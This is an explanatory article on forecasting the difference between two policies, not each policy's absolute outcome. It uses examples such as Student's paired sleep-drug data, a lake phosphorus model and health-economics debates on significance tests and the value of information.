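# Decision-relevant uncertainty: forecasting the difference between two policies instead of the absolute outcome

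## Outcomes, differences and the decision between two policies

Decision-relevant uncertainty is the part of a forecast's uncertainty that could change which option a decision maker should choose. The idea comes from statistics and decision analysis. It matters most when people compare policies using a model, meaning a set of equations or a computer program that works out what would follow from stated assumptions. A water authority may model a lake before it limits fertiliser, and a government may model the climate and the economy before it taxes carbon. The model produces one forecast for each option. Even when both forecasts are very uncertain, the model can often help with the choice, because the choice may depend on the difference between the forecasts, which can be much less uncertain than either forecast.

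*Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?* (Reichert and Borsuk, 2005) describes the problem for environmental models. When each policy is given its own probabilistic forecast, the range of possible outcomes is usually very wide, and often much wider than the gap between the policies' average forecasts. The choice of policy then appears to matter little, even though some policies clearly change the outcome in the desired direction. For example, if towns and farms discharge less phosphorus, less reaches the lake, even if the total is hard to forecast.

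Forecasts for two policies depend on many of the same unknowns, so an error that makes one forecast too high tends to make the other too high as well. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes much of this shared error, which can leave the difference far less uncertain than either forecast.

Suppose a commuter can take either of two routes to work. Both cross the same bridge, where the queue takes between 5 and 45 minutes. After the bridge, the ring road takes another 20 minutes and the high street another 25. On any given morning the queue is the same for both routes, so the commuter knows before leaving home that the ring road will be five minutes quicker. This is true even though the forecasts of total time, 25 to 65 minutes by the ring road and 30 to 70 by the high street, overlap almost entirely.

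This example is simplified. Roadworks on the ring road would delay only one route, which would change the difference between the two. The five-minute difference also doesn't help a commuter decide when to set the alarm, because that depends on the total travel time.

The same overlap occurs in climate projections. NCAR's *Uncertainty*, a guide from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, compares simulations of global temperature under several scenarios, which are assumed paths of future emissions. For 2041 to 2060, the slowest-warming simulation of the highest-emissions scenario warms less than the fastest-warming simulation of the lowest. The two simulations almost certainly come from different models, one that responds weakly to greenhouse gases and one that responds strongly. Comparing them is like comparing a short queue on one of the commuter's routes with a long queue on the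 other, so the overlap doesn't imply that cutting emissions might achieve nothing by mid-century.

### Level, difference and baseline

The *outcome level* is the value a model forecasts under one policy, such as the commuter's 25 to 65 minutes, or warming in 2100 if governments adopt a carbon tax. The *policy difference* is the outcome under one policy minus the outcome under another in the same possible future. A possible future is one complete setting of everything the decision maker neither controls nor knows, such as how strongly the climate responds or how fast the economy grows. The modeller holds all of that fixed, changes the policy and subtracts. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody observes a policy difference directly, but a model can forecast both outcomes.

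The *baseline* is the option to which someone compares a policy. Often it is no new policy, but it can be any other option, such as a cheaper policy. "The tax avoids 0.3 degrees of warming" is incomplete without a baseline, because the tax avoids less warming compared with a weaker tax than compared with no tax. Conditions can change even without a new policy, so forecasters must predict the baseline outcome too, and that forecast is usually as uncertain as the one for the policy.

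Climate scientists also use "baseline" to mean a period of past years from which they measure temperature change. *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the sixth scientific assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), uses periods such as 1850–1900 and 1995–2014. "Warming in 2100" is therefore already a difference between a future and the past, but it still counts as an outcome level because it describes the world under one policy.

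The two subtractions work in a similar way. Climate models disagree about the planet's absolute temperature, and subtracting each model's own past removes that bias. Measured warming is also less uncertain than measured absolute temperature. The chapter cites an estimate of 14.0 ± 0.5°C for the global average temperature in 1961–1990, while it puts the warming between 1850–1900 and 1986–2005 at 0.69°C, with a range of 0.52 to 0.82°C. The IPCC sees no strong relationship between the absolute global temperature a model simulates and how strongly the model warms, so a model that gets the absolute temperature wrong need not get the warming wrong.

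### Distributions, standard deviations and correlation

A *probability distribution* describes how likely each possible value of an unknown quantity is. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, calls it the standard way to express uncertainty about a number. Analysts with plenty of data can build the distribution from observed frequencies. More often they lack the data and have to ask experts, and the distribution then expresses a degree of belief. Words such as "likely", which some people prefer, are much less precise than they seem. When Morgan asked the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers which probabilities the word covered, the lowest probability that members would call "likely" varied across four orders of magnitude.

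The *standard deviation* measures how widely a distribution spreads around its average, in the units of the quantity itself. *Monte Carlo* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), a RAND Corporation paper, gives the usual interpretation for bell-shaped distributions, in which an error exceeds one standard deviation with probability 0.32 and two with probability 0.05. So if a forecast of 3 degrees has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, there is about a two in three chance that the truth lies between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees.

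The *correlation* between two quantities is a number between −1 and +1. It is near +1 when one tends to be high when the other is high, near −1 when one tends to be high when the other is low, and near 0 when there is neither tendency. How much subtracting one quantity from the other reduces uncertainty depends on their correlation, as an old medical trial shows.

Student's *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) analysed the change in sleep for ten patients who had each taken two sleeping drugs. On the first drug, the change ranged from a loss of 1.6 hours to a gain of 3.7, with an average gain of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 1.70. On the second, it ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 5.5, with an average gain of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1.90. The two sets of results overlap heavily, and seven of the ten patients gained less from the second drug than the largest gain on the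 first. But nine patients slept longer on the second drug than on the first, and the tenth slept the same on both. The average difference was 1.58 hours, with a standard deviation of only 1.17.

Student attributed that low figure to the two drugs acting similarly on the same patient. The correlation between the two sets of results works out at about 0.8. He calculated odds of about 8 to 1 that the first drug lengthens sleep, nearly 400 to 1 that the second does, and about 666 to 1 that the second is better than the first. With ten patients, he could therefore be more confident about which drug was better than about whether either one worked.

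Suppose the second column were shuffled, so that each patient's result on the first drug stood beside another patient's result on the second. The averages and standard deviations of both columns would not change, but the standard deviation of the differences would typically be about two and a half hours instead of 1.17. The original comparison was more precise because it paired each patient's two results. Statisticians describe such pairing with a *joint distribution*, which gives the probabilities of pairs of outcomes, one under each option. When a modeller publishes two forecasts side by side, each with its own range, the pairing is missing, as it is in Student's table after the shuffle.

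### Parameters, noise and structure

Forecasts go wrong for different reasons, and the reasons do not all behave alike under subtraction.

*Parameter uncertainty* is ignorance of the right values of a model's constants. Morgan's example is climate sensitivity, the rise in the earth's average temperature if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. The model has a slot for this number and nobody knows exactly what to put there. Modellers deal with it by running the model many times with different values, which NCAR calls a perturbed parameter ensemble. Climate sensitivity is a fact about the planet, so whatever its value, it is the same with a carbon tax and without one. (It also affects how much good the tax does, so it does not simply drop out.)

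*Simulation noise* is random variation between runs of a model with the same parameters. Many models include chance events, such as who infects whom in an epidemic, so their results vary from run to run. The IPCC chapter shows a hundred runs of one climate model that have the same outside influences on the climate and differ only in the timing of natural fluctuations. From 2011 to 2021, some runs warm and others cool, although the model's long-term trend is upward.

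Modellers can use more computing time to reduce the noise in an averaged result. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) splits the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of such a result into a part from parameters and a part from noise. Averaging over more runs divides the noise part by the number of runs and leaves the parameter part unchanged, so a hundred runs reduce the standard deviation from noise to a tenth of its single-run value. This gives a better estimate of the average outcome, but the real world is closer to a single run, where the noise is not averaged out.

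*Structural error* comes from the form of the model, such as a missing process or an incorrect connection between two things, and no choice of parameters removes it. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary for health research, recommends comparing models with different structures to see how much the structure matters. NCAR warns that such collections of models may miss part of the range, partly because the models may not be independent.

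Morgan and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built ICAM, an integrated assessment model, which combines the economy, emissions and climate to compare policies. They found that the model's structure could greatly affect its forecasts. Nine variants of one version differed in assumptions such as whether clean energy gets cheaper as users gain experience. The variants' average forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions in 2100, with no controls, ranged from 25 to 75 billion tonnes of carbon.

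Structural error may not cancel when two forecasts are compared. Kahn and Mann wrote that an analyst may disbelieve a model's absolute values because its idealisations are so rough, and still believe the qualitative features that the differences imply. Results from ICAM give some reason to doubt this. Morgan reports that an earlier version put the probability that a particular carbon tax would yield a positive net benefit (the value of its effects minus its cost) anywhere between 0.15 and 0.95, depending on the structural assumptions. Net benefit is already a difference between the tax and no tax, yet changing those assumptions moved the tax from probably not worthwhile to almost certainly worthwhile. Error about the commuter's bridge cancels because both routes use the same bridge, but modellers have to check case by case whether a missing process distorts both forecasts equally.

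NCAR's list of uncertainties also includes the scenario, meaning how much greenhouse gas societies will emit. Part of this is not uncertain to someone choosing a climate policy, because they are choosing it. The rest, such as what other countries emit, belongs to the possible future and stays the same under every option, unless the policy changes what others do.

### Where the idea came from

Experimenters were the first to focus on differences instead of absolute outcomes. After Student's paper, paired trials became a tool of farm research. Hilgendorf, in *"Student's" Method of Computing Probable Error in Agricultural Experiments* (1925), described how researchers at Lincoln in New Zealand used a seed drill to sow two varieties side by side, so that each pair of plots had nearly the same soil. They computed only the differences, because the yields themselves were of no direct interest. Users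 of the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer by random sampling, adopted the idea in the 1950s. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, put correlation between samples first among three ideas for getting more accuracy out of fewer runs. In 1957, Kahn and Mann suggested reusing the same random numbers to compare two bombing strategies, and remarked that in many complicated problems only the comparison is of interest. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) treats that technique as standard for comparing interventions, and Hamrick (2011), in *The Method of Common Random Numbers*, lists "matched pairs", a term from experiments, among its other names. In the 2000s, Reichert and Borsuk brought the idea to environmental decision support, where they applied it to the forecasts that modellers give decision makers. They offered the uncertainty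 of the difference as an addition to the usual forecasts.

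## How errors shared by both policies cancel

A few lines of algebra show exactly how much a correlation like the one in Student's sleep data reduces the uncertainty of a difference.

### The variance of a difference

Let A be the outcome level under one policy and B the level under the other, in the same possible future. Each is an average forecast plus an error, so A = a + e and B = b + h. The policy difference is then (a − b) + (e − h), and its error is e − h. Variance is the average squared error, and squaring this one gives

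(e − h)² = e² + h² − 2eh

Averaged over all possible futures, e² gives the variance of A, h² gives the variance of B, and eh gives a quantity called the *covariance* of A and B. So

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two errors usually have the same sign, and then the last term makes the difference less uncertain. Nothing here requires a bell-shaped distribution. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Variance of a sum* contains the same argument for adding two quantities, where the last term has a plus sign. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. With ρ for the correlation and SD for standard deviation, the formula becomes

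Var(A − B) = SD(A)² + SD(B)² − 2ρ × SD(A) × SD(B)

A worked example in XYZ Homework's *Online Statistics Education* has scores for the same people under two conditions, with standard deviations of 11.31 and 12.32 and a correlation of 0.80. The variances add up to 279.8. Subtracting the correlation term, 222.9, leaves a variance of 56.9, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 7.54. With no correlation, it would have been 16.7.

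FIDUCEO (2018), a European project on satellite climate records, taught two extreme cases of error correlation at a workshop. Random noise is independent between two readings from a sensor, so the correlation of their errors is 0. A thermometer with a systematic error passes the same error to every value that depends on it, so the correlation is 1. For forecasts of two policies, the correlation is nearly always somewhere in between.

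Suppose each forecast's error is the sum of a part common to both forecasts and an independent part of its own, and that both forecasts have the same total variance. The correlation between the errors then equals the fraction of the variance that is common. Subtracting one forecast from the other removes the common part but leaves both independent parts. The difference is therefore less uncertain than a single forecast only if the common part has a larger variance than one independent part, which means a correlation above one half.

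When the two standard deviations differ, the threshold moves. The difference has a smaller variance than A only if SD(B)² is less than 2ρ × SD(A) × SD(B), which simplifies to

ρ > SD(B) / (2 × SD(A))

If B's forecast is one and a half times as uncertain as A's, the correlation between their errors has to exceed 0.75 for the difference to be less uncertain than A's forecast alone. If B's forecast is more than twice as uncertain as A's, no correlation is high enough. The next table shows the simpler case, in which both forecasts are equally uncertain.

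| Correlation between the forecasts | SD of the difference, as a multiple of the SD of either forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 |

Most of the benefit comes at correlations close to 1. Raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 more than halves the remaining uncertainty, so describing two forecasts as "highly correlated" without giving a number isn't very informative.

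Clinical trials show that a positive correlation can easily be too low for subtraction to reduce variance. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* collected 464 correlations between patients' scores at the start of a trial and at follow-up, from 20 trials. They averaged 0.50 and ranged from −0.13 to 0.91, with the middle half between 0.41 and 0.60. So in nearly half of these cases, the change in score varied more than the follow-up score alone, if the scores were about equally spread at both times. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the same variance formula and warn that using the change in score adds variance when the correlation is low. These correlations were measured across patients, and two runs of one policy model may be far more strongly correlated.

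Trial analysts can also avoid the problem by adjusting for the starting score by regression, which in effect subtracts only as much of it as helps to predict the later one. *Stratification in small randomised clinical trials and analysis of covariance* (Senn, König and Posch, 2026) shows that in large trials this adjustment is never worse. At a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the variance of the estimated treatment effect by a quarter, while subtracting the whole score does not reduce it at all. But trial analysts can choose how much to subtract only because they use the starting score to help measure something else, the treatment effect. Someone comparing two policies has to subtract all of B, because they want to know A − B itself, however uncertain it is.

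### A lake with two sources of phosphorus

Reichert and Borsuk based their formal analysis on the dependence between outcomes under different policies and illustrated it with a simple model of phosphorus reaching a lake. The example here is similar but uses invented numbers.

A river carries 50 ± 15 tonnes of phosphorus a year into a lake, where ± means one standard deviation. A sewage treatment plant adds 20 ± 3 tonnes. The water authority could upgrade the plant, which would remove a fraction 0.50 ± 0.05 of the plant's load. The three unknowns are independent of each other. With R for the river's load, P for the plant's load and f for the fraction removed, the two outcome levels are

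without the upgrade: R + P

with the upgrade: R + (1 − f)P

The first forecast averages 70 tonnes, with a variance of 15² + 3² = 234 and so a standard deviation of 15.3. The second averages 60 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 15.1, nearly all due to the river. On a chart, the two forecasts would overlap heavily.

Subtracting the second level from the first leaves fP, the amount the upgrade removes, which averages 10 tonnes. Uncertainty about f contributes (20 × 0.05)² = 1 to its variance, uncertainty about P contributes (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25, and the two together contribute a further 0.02. The total is 3.27, so the difference is 10 ± 1.8 tonnes. The general formula, which adds the variances of the two levels and subtracts twice their covariance, gives the same result, 234 + 228.3 − 2 × 229.5 = 3.3. The river accounts for 225 of the 229.5 covariance, and the correlation between the levels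 is 0.993.

An analyst who has only the two published forecasts, 70 ± 15.3 and 60 ± 15.1, might treat them as independent. The variances would then add up to 462, and the difference would be 10 ± 21.5. If the distributions are bell-shaped, this gives a 68% probability that the upgrade reduces the load. With the correct standard deviation of 1.8, zero is 5.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the probability that the upgrade fails to help is about one in 60 million. Even that probability is above zero only because the bell curve extends to negative values. The example assumes that the plant pollutes and that the upgrade removes some of the pollution, so P and f are both positive and the upgrade must reduce the load.

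The 32% chance of harm comes from comparing the policies across different possible futures, like comparing the commuter's short queue on one route with a long queue on the other. In a future with R = 35, P = 16 and f = 0.55, the lake receives 51 tonnes without the upgrade and 42.2 with it. In one with R = 65, P = 24 and f = 0.45, it receives 89 tonnes without the upgrade and 78.2 with it. Comparing 51 tonnes from the first future with 78.2 from the second makes the upgrade seem to add 27 tonnes of phosphorus, but the increase comes from the river.

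The 68% applies to a different comparison. If a second, similar lake had its own river and an upgraded plant, 68% would be the probability that it receives less phosphorus than the first lake does without an upgrade.

Two published forecasts are not enough to calculate the error in their difference, which also depends on the correlation between their errors. Forecasts of 70 ± 15.3 and 60 ± 15.1 are compatible with an error in the difference anywhere from ± 0.2 to ± 30.4. Analysts who lack the correlation often use the rule for independent errors, which is to add the squares of the errors and take the square root. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) used this rule in a study of policies for private cars. Varying the model's inputs changed single scenarios by up to 30–40%, and comparisons between pairs of scenarios by up to 60%, which is close to 40% × 1.41, the result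 for zero correlation. But both scenarios come from the same model, so changing an input they share should move both, often in the same direction. The study describes its variations as judgements rather than measured errors and says the combined figure should not be read as uncertainty, although it also offers the 60% as an indication of the uncertainty that policy-makers face.

### What subtraction does to four kinds of unknown

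Suppose an unknown z adds pz to the outcome under one policy and qz to the outcome under the other, where p and q are fixed numbers. It then contributes (p − q)z to the difference between the outcomes. This contribution is zero when p equals q, and its size grows with the gap between them.

An additive shared error, where p = q, cancels in the difference however large it is. The river's load, for example, accounts for 96% of the variance in the level without the upgrade but none of the variance in the difference, so measuring the river better would not improve the estimate of the upgrade's effect.

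*Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) compares rules for making decisions about people when analysts know the outcomes only for those the current rule selected. A lender, for example, doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. When the current rule and a proposed one treat an applicant alike, the unknown outcome counts equally for both and cancels, so only the applicants on whom the rules disagree make the comparison uncertain.

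Models can also forecast different levels but similar changes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports a comparison of three models of how acid affects lakes and their surroundings. Under scenarios of increasing acidity, the models gave similar forecasts of the change in a lake's capacity to neutralise acid, but different forecasts of how many lakes would fall below a given capacity. Additive errors would produce this pattern, since a model that starts every lake too high can still get the change right. All three models could still be wrong about the change if they omit the same process.

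If an unknown scale factor k multiplies the outcomes of both policies, they are ka and kb, and their difference is k(a − b). A smaller gap between a and b reduces the absolute uncertainty in the difference but leaves the percentage uncertainty unchanged. In the lake example, the plant's load is uncertain by 3 tonnes in 20, or 15%. The upgrade removes about half of this load, so the load adds 1.5 tonnes of uncertainty to an average difference of 10 tonnes, which is again 15%. Climate sensitivity acts roughly as a scale factor on the warming that an emissions policy avoids.

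A shared scale factor k can't change which policy comes out ahead, as long as k is positive. It also cancels in the ratio between the two outcomes. If k is the only unknown, a modeller may know exactly what percentage a policy will save without knowing how many tonnes it will save.

In *Product Carbon Footprints and Their Uncertainties in Comparative Decision Contexts*, Henriksson, Heijungs and colleagues (2015) discuss aluminium, whose emissions per kilogram can differ a hundredfold depending on where it was smelted. Buyers can rarely trace the origin, so they suggest comparing products using a global average for all aluminium. If two products contain the same amount of aluminium, the error from its unknown origin is additive and shared, so it cancels. If one contains 2 kilograms and the other 1, the emissions from the extra kilogram can still vary a hundredfold, and that uncertainty remains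 in the difference.

An option-specific error affects only one outcome, so p or q is zero and the full error remains in the difference. For example, the fraction f adds 1 tonne of uncertainty to both the level with the upgrade and the difference. When each option has its own independent error, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances.

In their main case, Henriksson and colleagues compared the greenhouse gases from a tonne of Vietnamese catfish raised on 36 small family farms and on 36 large corporate farms. Apart from feed, both kinds of farm used the same supplies in different quantities, so the emissions per unit of electricity or transport were unknown scale factors common to both. So were the factors that convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents. The emissions from the fish ponds were specific to each kind of farm. The researchers drew all the unknowns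 1,000 times. In each draw, they used the same shared values for both kinds of farm and separate values for the ponds, then subtracted one footprint from the other.

Both footprints varied widely, but the median difference was 824 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of fish, in favour of the corporate farms, with a p-value below 0.001. The p-value deserves some caution because it concerns the median of the simulated differences. More simulation runs estimate that median more precisely without adding any information about the ponds, so with enough runs even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. The share of runs in which the family farms had the larger footprint would better measure how sure a buyer can be.

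Paired draws were not standard practice in this field. Henriksson and colleagues list fifteen earlier comparisons that took uncertainty into account. Eight of them drew the inputs for each product independently, so they treated errors shared by the products as if they were separate.

A policy can change how much an unknown affects the outcome, or even the direction of its effect. Suppose a ministry can subsidise one of two wheat varieties without knowing next year's rainfall. The first variety tolerates drought but rots in wet soil, so it yields 6 tonnes per hectare on average, minus 1 tonne for each standard deviation of extra rain. The second yields 6.5 tonnes on average, plus 1 tonne for the same extra rain. Each yield has a standard deviation of 1 tonne, but the second minus the first is 0.5 ± 2 tonnes. The difference is twice as uncertain as either yield because the two yields have a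 correlation of −1.

An unknown can make the difference between two policies more uncertain than the less sensitive outcome even when it pushes both outcomes in the same direction. This happens if one policy makes the outcome more than twice as sensitive to the unknown as the other does. In the lake example, floods could have this effect if the authority built ponds that trap phosphorus in calm weather and release it in a flood.

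Whether an unknown is an additive shared error or a scale factor depends on the policies being compared. Suppose that instead of upgrading the plant, the authority pays farmers to plant grass strips that keep exactly 20% of the river's load out of the water. The river's load was an additive shared error for the upgrade, but it is a scale factor for the grass strips, which remove 10 ± 3 tonnes. The difference between the two policies is 0 ± 3.5 tonnes. The river's load cancelled when the question was whether to upgrade the plant at all, but it contributes almost three quarters of the variance in this comparison. An analyst who changes the baseline has to work out again which errors cancel.

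The exact cancellation also depends on the modeller's assumption that the upgrade does not change the river's load, which is why the same R appears in both formulas. If towns upstream respond to a cleaner lake by spending less on their own sewage works, the river will carry more phosphorus after the upgrade, and the model's estimate of 10 ± 1.8 will be too optimistic and its range too narrow. This is a structural error, so running the model with other values of R would not reveal it.

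### Absolute and relative uncertainty

Shared errors make the difference between two policies less uncertain in tonnes or degrees, but its relative uncertainty can still be larger because the difference is usually much smaller than either outcome. Suppose one policy leads to an outcome of 100 ± 20 and another to 95 ± 20, with a correlation of 0.95. From the table, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.32 × 20, so it is 5 ± 6.3. That uncertainty is smaller than the 20 units on each outcome, but it is 126% of the difference, compared with about 20% of each outcome.

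A modeller could truthfully describe the same result as a two-thirds cut in uncertainty from pairing the forecasts or as a policy effect barely distinguishable from zero. Pairing still helps somewhat. With normal distributions, the probability that the first policy gives the higher outcome is 57% if the forecasts are independent and 79% if their correlation is 0.95. The correlation would have to be 0.992 for the difference to be two standard deviations from zero, and 0.9988 for the difference to be as precise in percentage terms as the forecast of each policy's outcome.

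When two forecasts are equally uncertain, their difference is relatively more precise than the first level only if the multiple in the table is smaller than the difference divided by that level. A policy that changes the outcome by 5% needs a multiple below 0.05. The lake upgrade narrowly passes this test. Its effect is a seventh of the level, and the uncertainty in the effect is about an eighth of the uncertainty in the level, so the relative uncertainty falls only from 22% to 18%, even though the error from the river has cancelled.

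Errors specific to one option matter most for small policies, because they can stay the same size as the policy's effect shrinks, whereas the error from a scale factor shrinks with the effect. Eckhardt, Breuer and Frede (2003), in *Parameter uncertainty and the significance of simulated land use change effects*, estimated how much land use must change before the effect can be distinguished from such errors. They modelled an artificial river catchment, the area that drains into a river, and varied the constants that describe forest, pasture and arable land within their natural ranges. They counted two kinds of land as distinguishable if independently drawn versions of each gave distinct results with a normalised probability of at least 90%. For long-term average streamflow, forest and pasture were distinguishable when each covered the whole catchment. When only part of the catchment changed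 from one to the other, about 25% of the area had to change before the effect was distinguishable.

The independent draws probably account for much of that 25%. If land that stays pasture has the same constants in both runs, its errors cancel. The effect of planting trees and its uncertainty are then both roughly proportional to the area planted, so the direction of the effect is as clear for 5% of the catchment as for 50%. The study notes that 25% compares well with the results of paired catchment studies, in which hydrologists observe two real catchments and change the land in one of them. Those catchments differ in soil and vegetation, so independent errors are a reasonable description. But when a planner asks what new forest would do to one particular river, everything outside the new forest is the same land under both policies.

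## When a choice depends on the difference and when it depends on the level

Even when modellers are sure that a policy has an effect, the effect may not be worth the policy's cost. To choose between policies, someone has to value the outcomes as well as forecast them. Decision theory combines the two, and *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) illustrates the standard set-up with an umbrella. A person decides whether to take one without knowing whether it will rain. A utility function scores each combination of action and weather, with the worst score for leaving the umbrella at home when it rains. The person chooses the action with the higher *expected utility*, which is the average of the action's scores weighted by the probabilities of rain and no rain.

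In the simplest case, utility is net benefit, and every extra tonne counts as much as the last. The expected value of a difference equals the difference between the expected values, so option A is better than option B exactly when the expected value of A minus B is above zero.

The lake upgrade removes 10 ± 1.8 tonnes of phosphorus a year. Suppose it costs as much each year as the water authority would pay to keep 8 tonnes out of the lake. Let D be the net benefit of upgrading minus the net benefit of leaving the plant alone. Then D is 2 ± 1.8 tonnes, so the authority should upgrade.

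### Does the choice need the correlation?

That decision did not depend on the 1.8. An analyst who wrongly treated the two forecasts as independent would put D at 2 ± 21.5 and still recommend the upgrade, because the average is still 2. This is a serious objection to the idea that decision makers need the uncertainty of the difference. The expected utility of each option depends only on the distribution of outcomes under that option, so the correlation between the forecasts has no effect, even if utility is a complicated function of the outcome. Someone who must choose between two options today and cares only about expected utility can ignore the correlation.

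The objection assumes that the analyst has the right averages. *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons*, an online essay, argues that estimating the value of each option separately isn't always enough. In its example, Alice estimates the value of one option and Bob estimates the other. Dividing the work this way could also go wrong for the lake. Suppose Alice forecasts the load without the upgrade and assumes that the river brings 50 tonnes, while Bob forecasts the load with the upgrade and assumes 55. Both guesses are reasonable when the river's load is uncertain by 15 tonnes. But Alice's total is 70 and Bob's is 65, so the upgrade seems to remove only 5 tonnes. That is less than the 8 needed to justify its cost, so the authority turns down a good project. If one person had made both forecasts, using either figure for the river, the difference would have been 10.

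Even when the averages are right, some things other than today's choice depend on the distribution of D. One is the chance of harm, meaning here the chance that the upgrade removes too little to justify its cost. If D is normally distributed, that chance is 13% with the correct spread of 1.8 and 46% with the mistaken spread of 21.5. Expected utility gives no separate weight to the chance of harm, but officials who have to defend a decision often care about it.

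Regret also depends on the pairing, because it is the loss from not having chosen the option that was best in a given state of the world. If the authority upgrades, its regret is 1 tonne when the new equipment removes 7 tonnes and zero when it removes 9.

The value of research is a better answer to the objection, because it matters even to someone who cares only about expected utility. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average gain from learning the truth before choosing. Without research, the authority chooses once, and on average it gets E[D] if it upgrades and 0 if it doesn't. With perfect information it would upgrade only in those futures where D is positive, so it would get D or 0 in each future, whichever is larger. The gain is

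EVPI = E[max(D, 0)] − max(E[D], 0)

The separate distributions of two options' payoffs aren't enough to calculate the value of knowing the payoffs before choosing. Suppose each option pays either 0 or 10, with equal probability. If they always pay the same amount, it doesn't matter which one a person picks, so the information is worth nothing. If one pays 10 exactly when the other pays 0, a person who knew the payoffs would always get 10 instead of 5 on average, so the information is worth 5. If the two payoffs are independent, it is worth 2.5.

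When D is normal, with a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, the formula becomes

EVPI = s × φ(m/s) − |m| × Φ(−|m|/s)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. For the lake, this gives 1.8 × 0.215 − 2 × 0.133, or about 0.12 tonnes a year. With the forecasts wrongly treated as independent, it gives 21.5 × 0.397 − 2 × 0.463, or about 7.6 tonnes. Both numbers are also the average regret from upgrading.

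An authority that made this mistake would be willing to spend almost as much on research as on the upgrade. It would probably study the river, which seems to be the main source of uncertainty but has no bearing on the choice. An exact measurement of the plant's load would be worth about 0.06 tonnes a year, and an exact figure for the fraction that the upgrade removes would be worth about 0.01.

### Claxton's argument against significance tests

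The upgrade's net benefit, D, is only 1.1 standard deviations above zero, so it is not statistically significant by the usual test. A cautious authority might therefore keep the old plant until the evidence improves, but on average it would give up a net benefit of 2 tonnes a year by doing so.

Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued against this way of deciding in health care. In *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, Dakin and Wordsworth restate the argument that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant, and use the uncertainty mainly to decide what research to do next. Health economists write the difference in net benefit as K × Δe − Δc, where Δe is the average extra health from the new treatment, Δc is its average extra cost, and K is what the service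 will pay for one unit of health.

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020) gives the reasoning for choosing between treatments without a significance test. The health service has to use one of the treatments and can't defer the choice. Wrongly keeping the old treatment harms patients just as much as wrongly adopting the new one, so it doesn't matter which is current practice, but a significance test puts the whole burden of proof on the new treatment.

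Dakin and Wordsworth give the example of a Scottish trial of 580 couples with unexplained infertility. Insemination cost significantly more than doing nothing and led to six more live births per 100 women (p = 0.09). Some analysts still used cost-minimisation, which treats a non-significant difference in effect as zero and compares only the costs. By that method, doing nothing is the better choice and further research has almost no value. But the extra births cost £5,604 each, and in surveys people valued a birth at £10,000 or more, so insemination has the higher expected net benefit even at £10,000. Perfect information would be worth £11.4 million over ten years, because the evidence still leaves a real chance that insemination is the worse choice.

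Dakin and Wordsworth also simulated trials in which two treatments differed significantly in net benefit but not in costs or effects. Net benefit combines costs and effects, so its variance depends on the correlation between them, which separate tests of cost and effect leave out. The variance of a policy difference likewise depends on the correlation between the two forecasts.

Critics have mostly challenged the premise that the choice can't wait. Palmer and Smith (1999), in *Incorporating Option Values Into the Economic Evaluation of Health Care Technologies*, pointed out that health services often can wait, and that they can't recover the money if they invest and then change their minds. In their example, an investment costs 4,500 and brings in either 400 a year for ever, with probability 0.4, or 200 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5%, its expected net benefit is 1,100, so the simple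 rule is to invest. But if the investor will learn the true figure in a year, waiting and then investing only if it is 400 has an expected net benefit of 1,333.

The formula for perfect information explains the gap. The investment is worth 3,500 in the good case and −500 in the bad one. Learning which case holds is worth 0.4 × 3,500 − 1,100 = 300, and a year's delay costs 67, so waiting gains 233. If the lower income were 230 a year instead of 200, the investment would be profitable in both cases, so the information couldn't change the choice and waiting would only lose money.

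*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) sets out three choices for a health service considering a treatment: adopt it without further research, delay it and run a trial, or adopt it and run a trial. If adoption is irreversible, delay is better when the expected value of the trial's evidence exceeds its expected cost, including the loss to patients who go without the better treatment during the delay. If the service can reverse its decision at some cost, adopting during the trial may be best, though the cost of reversal makes the trial less valuable.

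Adoption can also prevent the research. Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2011) note in *Dangerous omissions* that many agencies can approve or refuse a treatment but can't commission trials of it. Once they approve it, its maker has less reason to pay for a trial, and doctors may think it unethical to give some patients the older treatment. Claxton therefore came to qualify his own rule. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012) wrote *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies* for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. They concluded that the right guidance depends only partly on expected cost-effectiveness. A treatment NICE expects to be cost-effective may still need to be used only in research if approval would make the research impossible, or if adoption has large costs that the service can't recover.

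In a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear, the steroids cost £347 per extra child cured, which is good value if a cure is worth £1,000. But Dakin and Wordsworth calculate that there is at most a 65% chance that steroids make a cure any more likely. On a broader measure of health, the children on steroids did slightly worse than those on the placebo. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that the health service might fund the drug only as part of research.

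These replies add an option, waiting to find out more, but they don't justify the significance test. An analyst can calculate the expected net benefit of waiting and compare it with that of the other options. That calculation requires the distribution of D, so once waiting is possible, the correlation between the forecasts matters to the choice itself.

### Comparing policies in each state of the world

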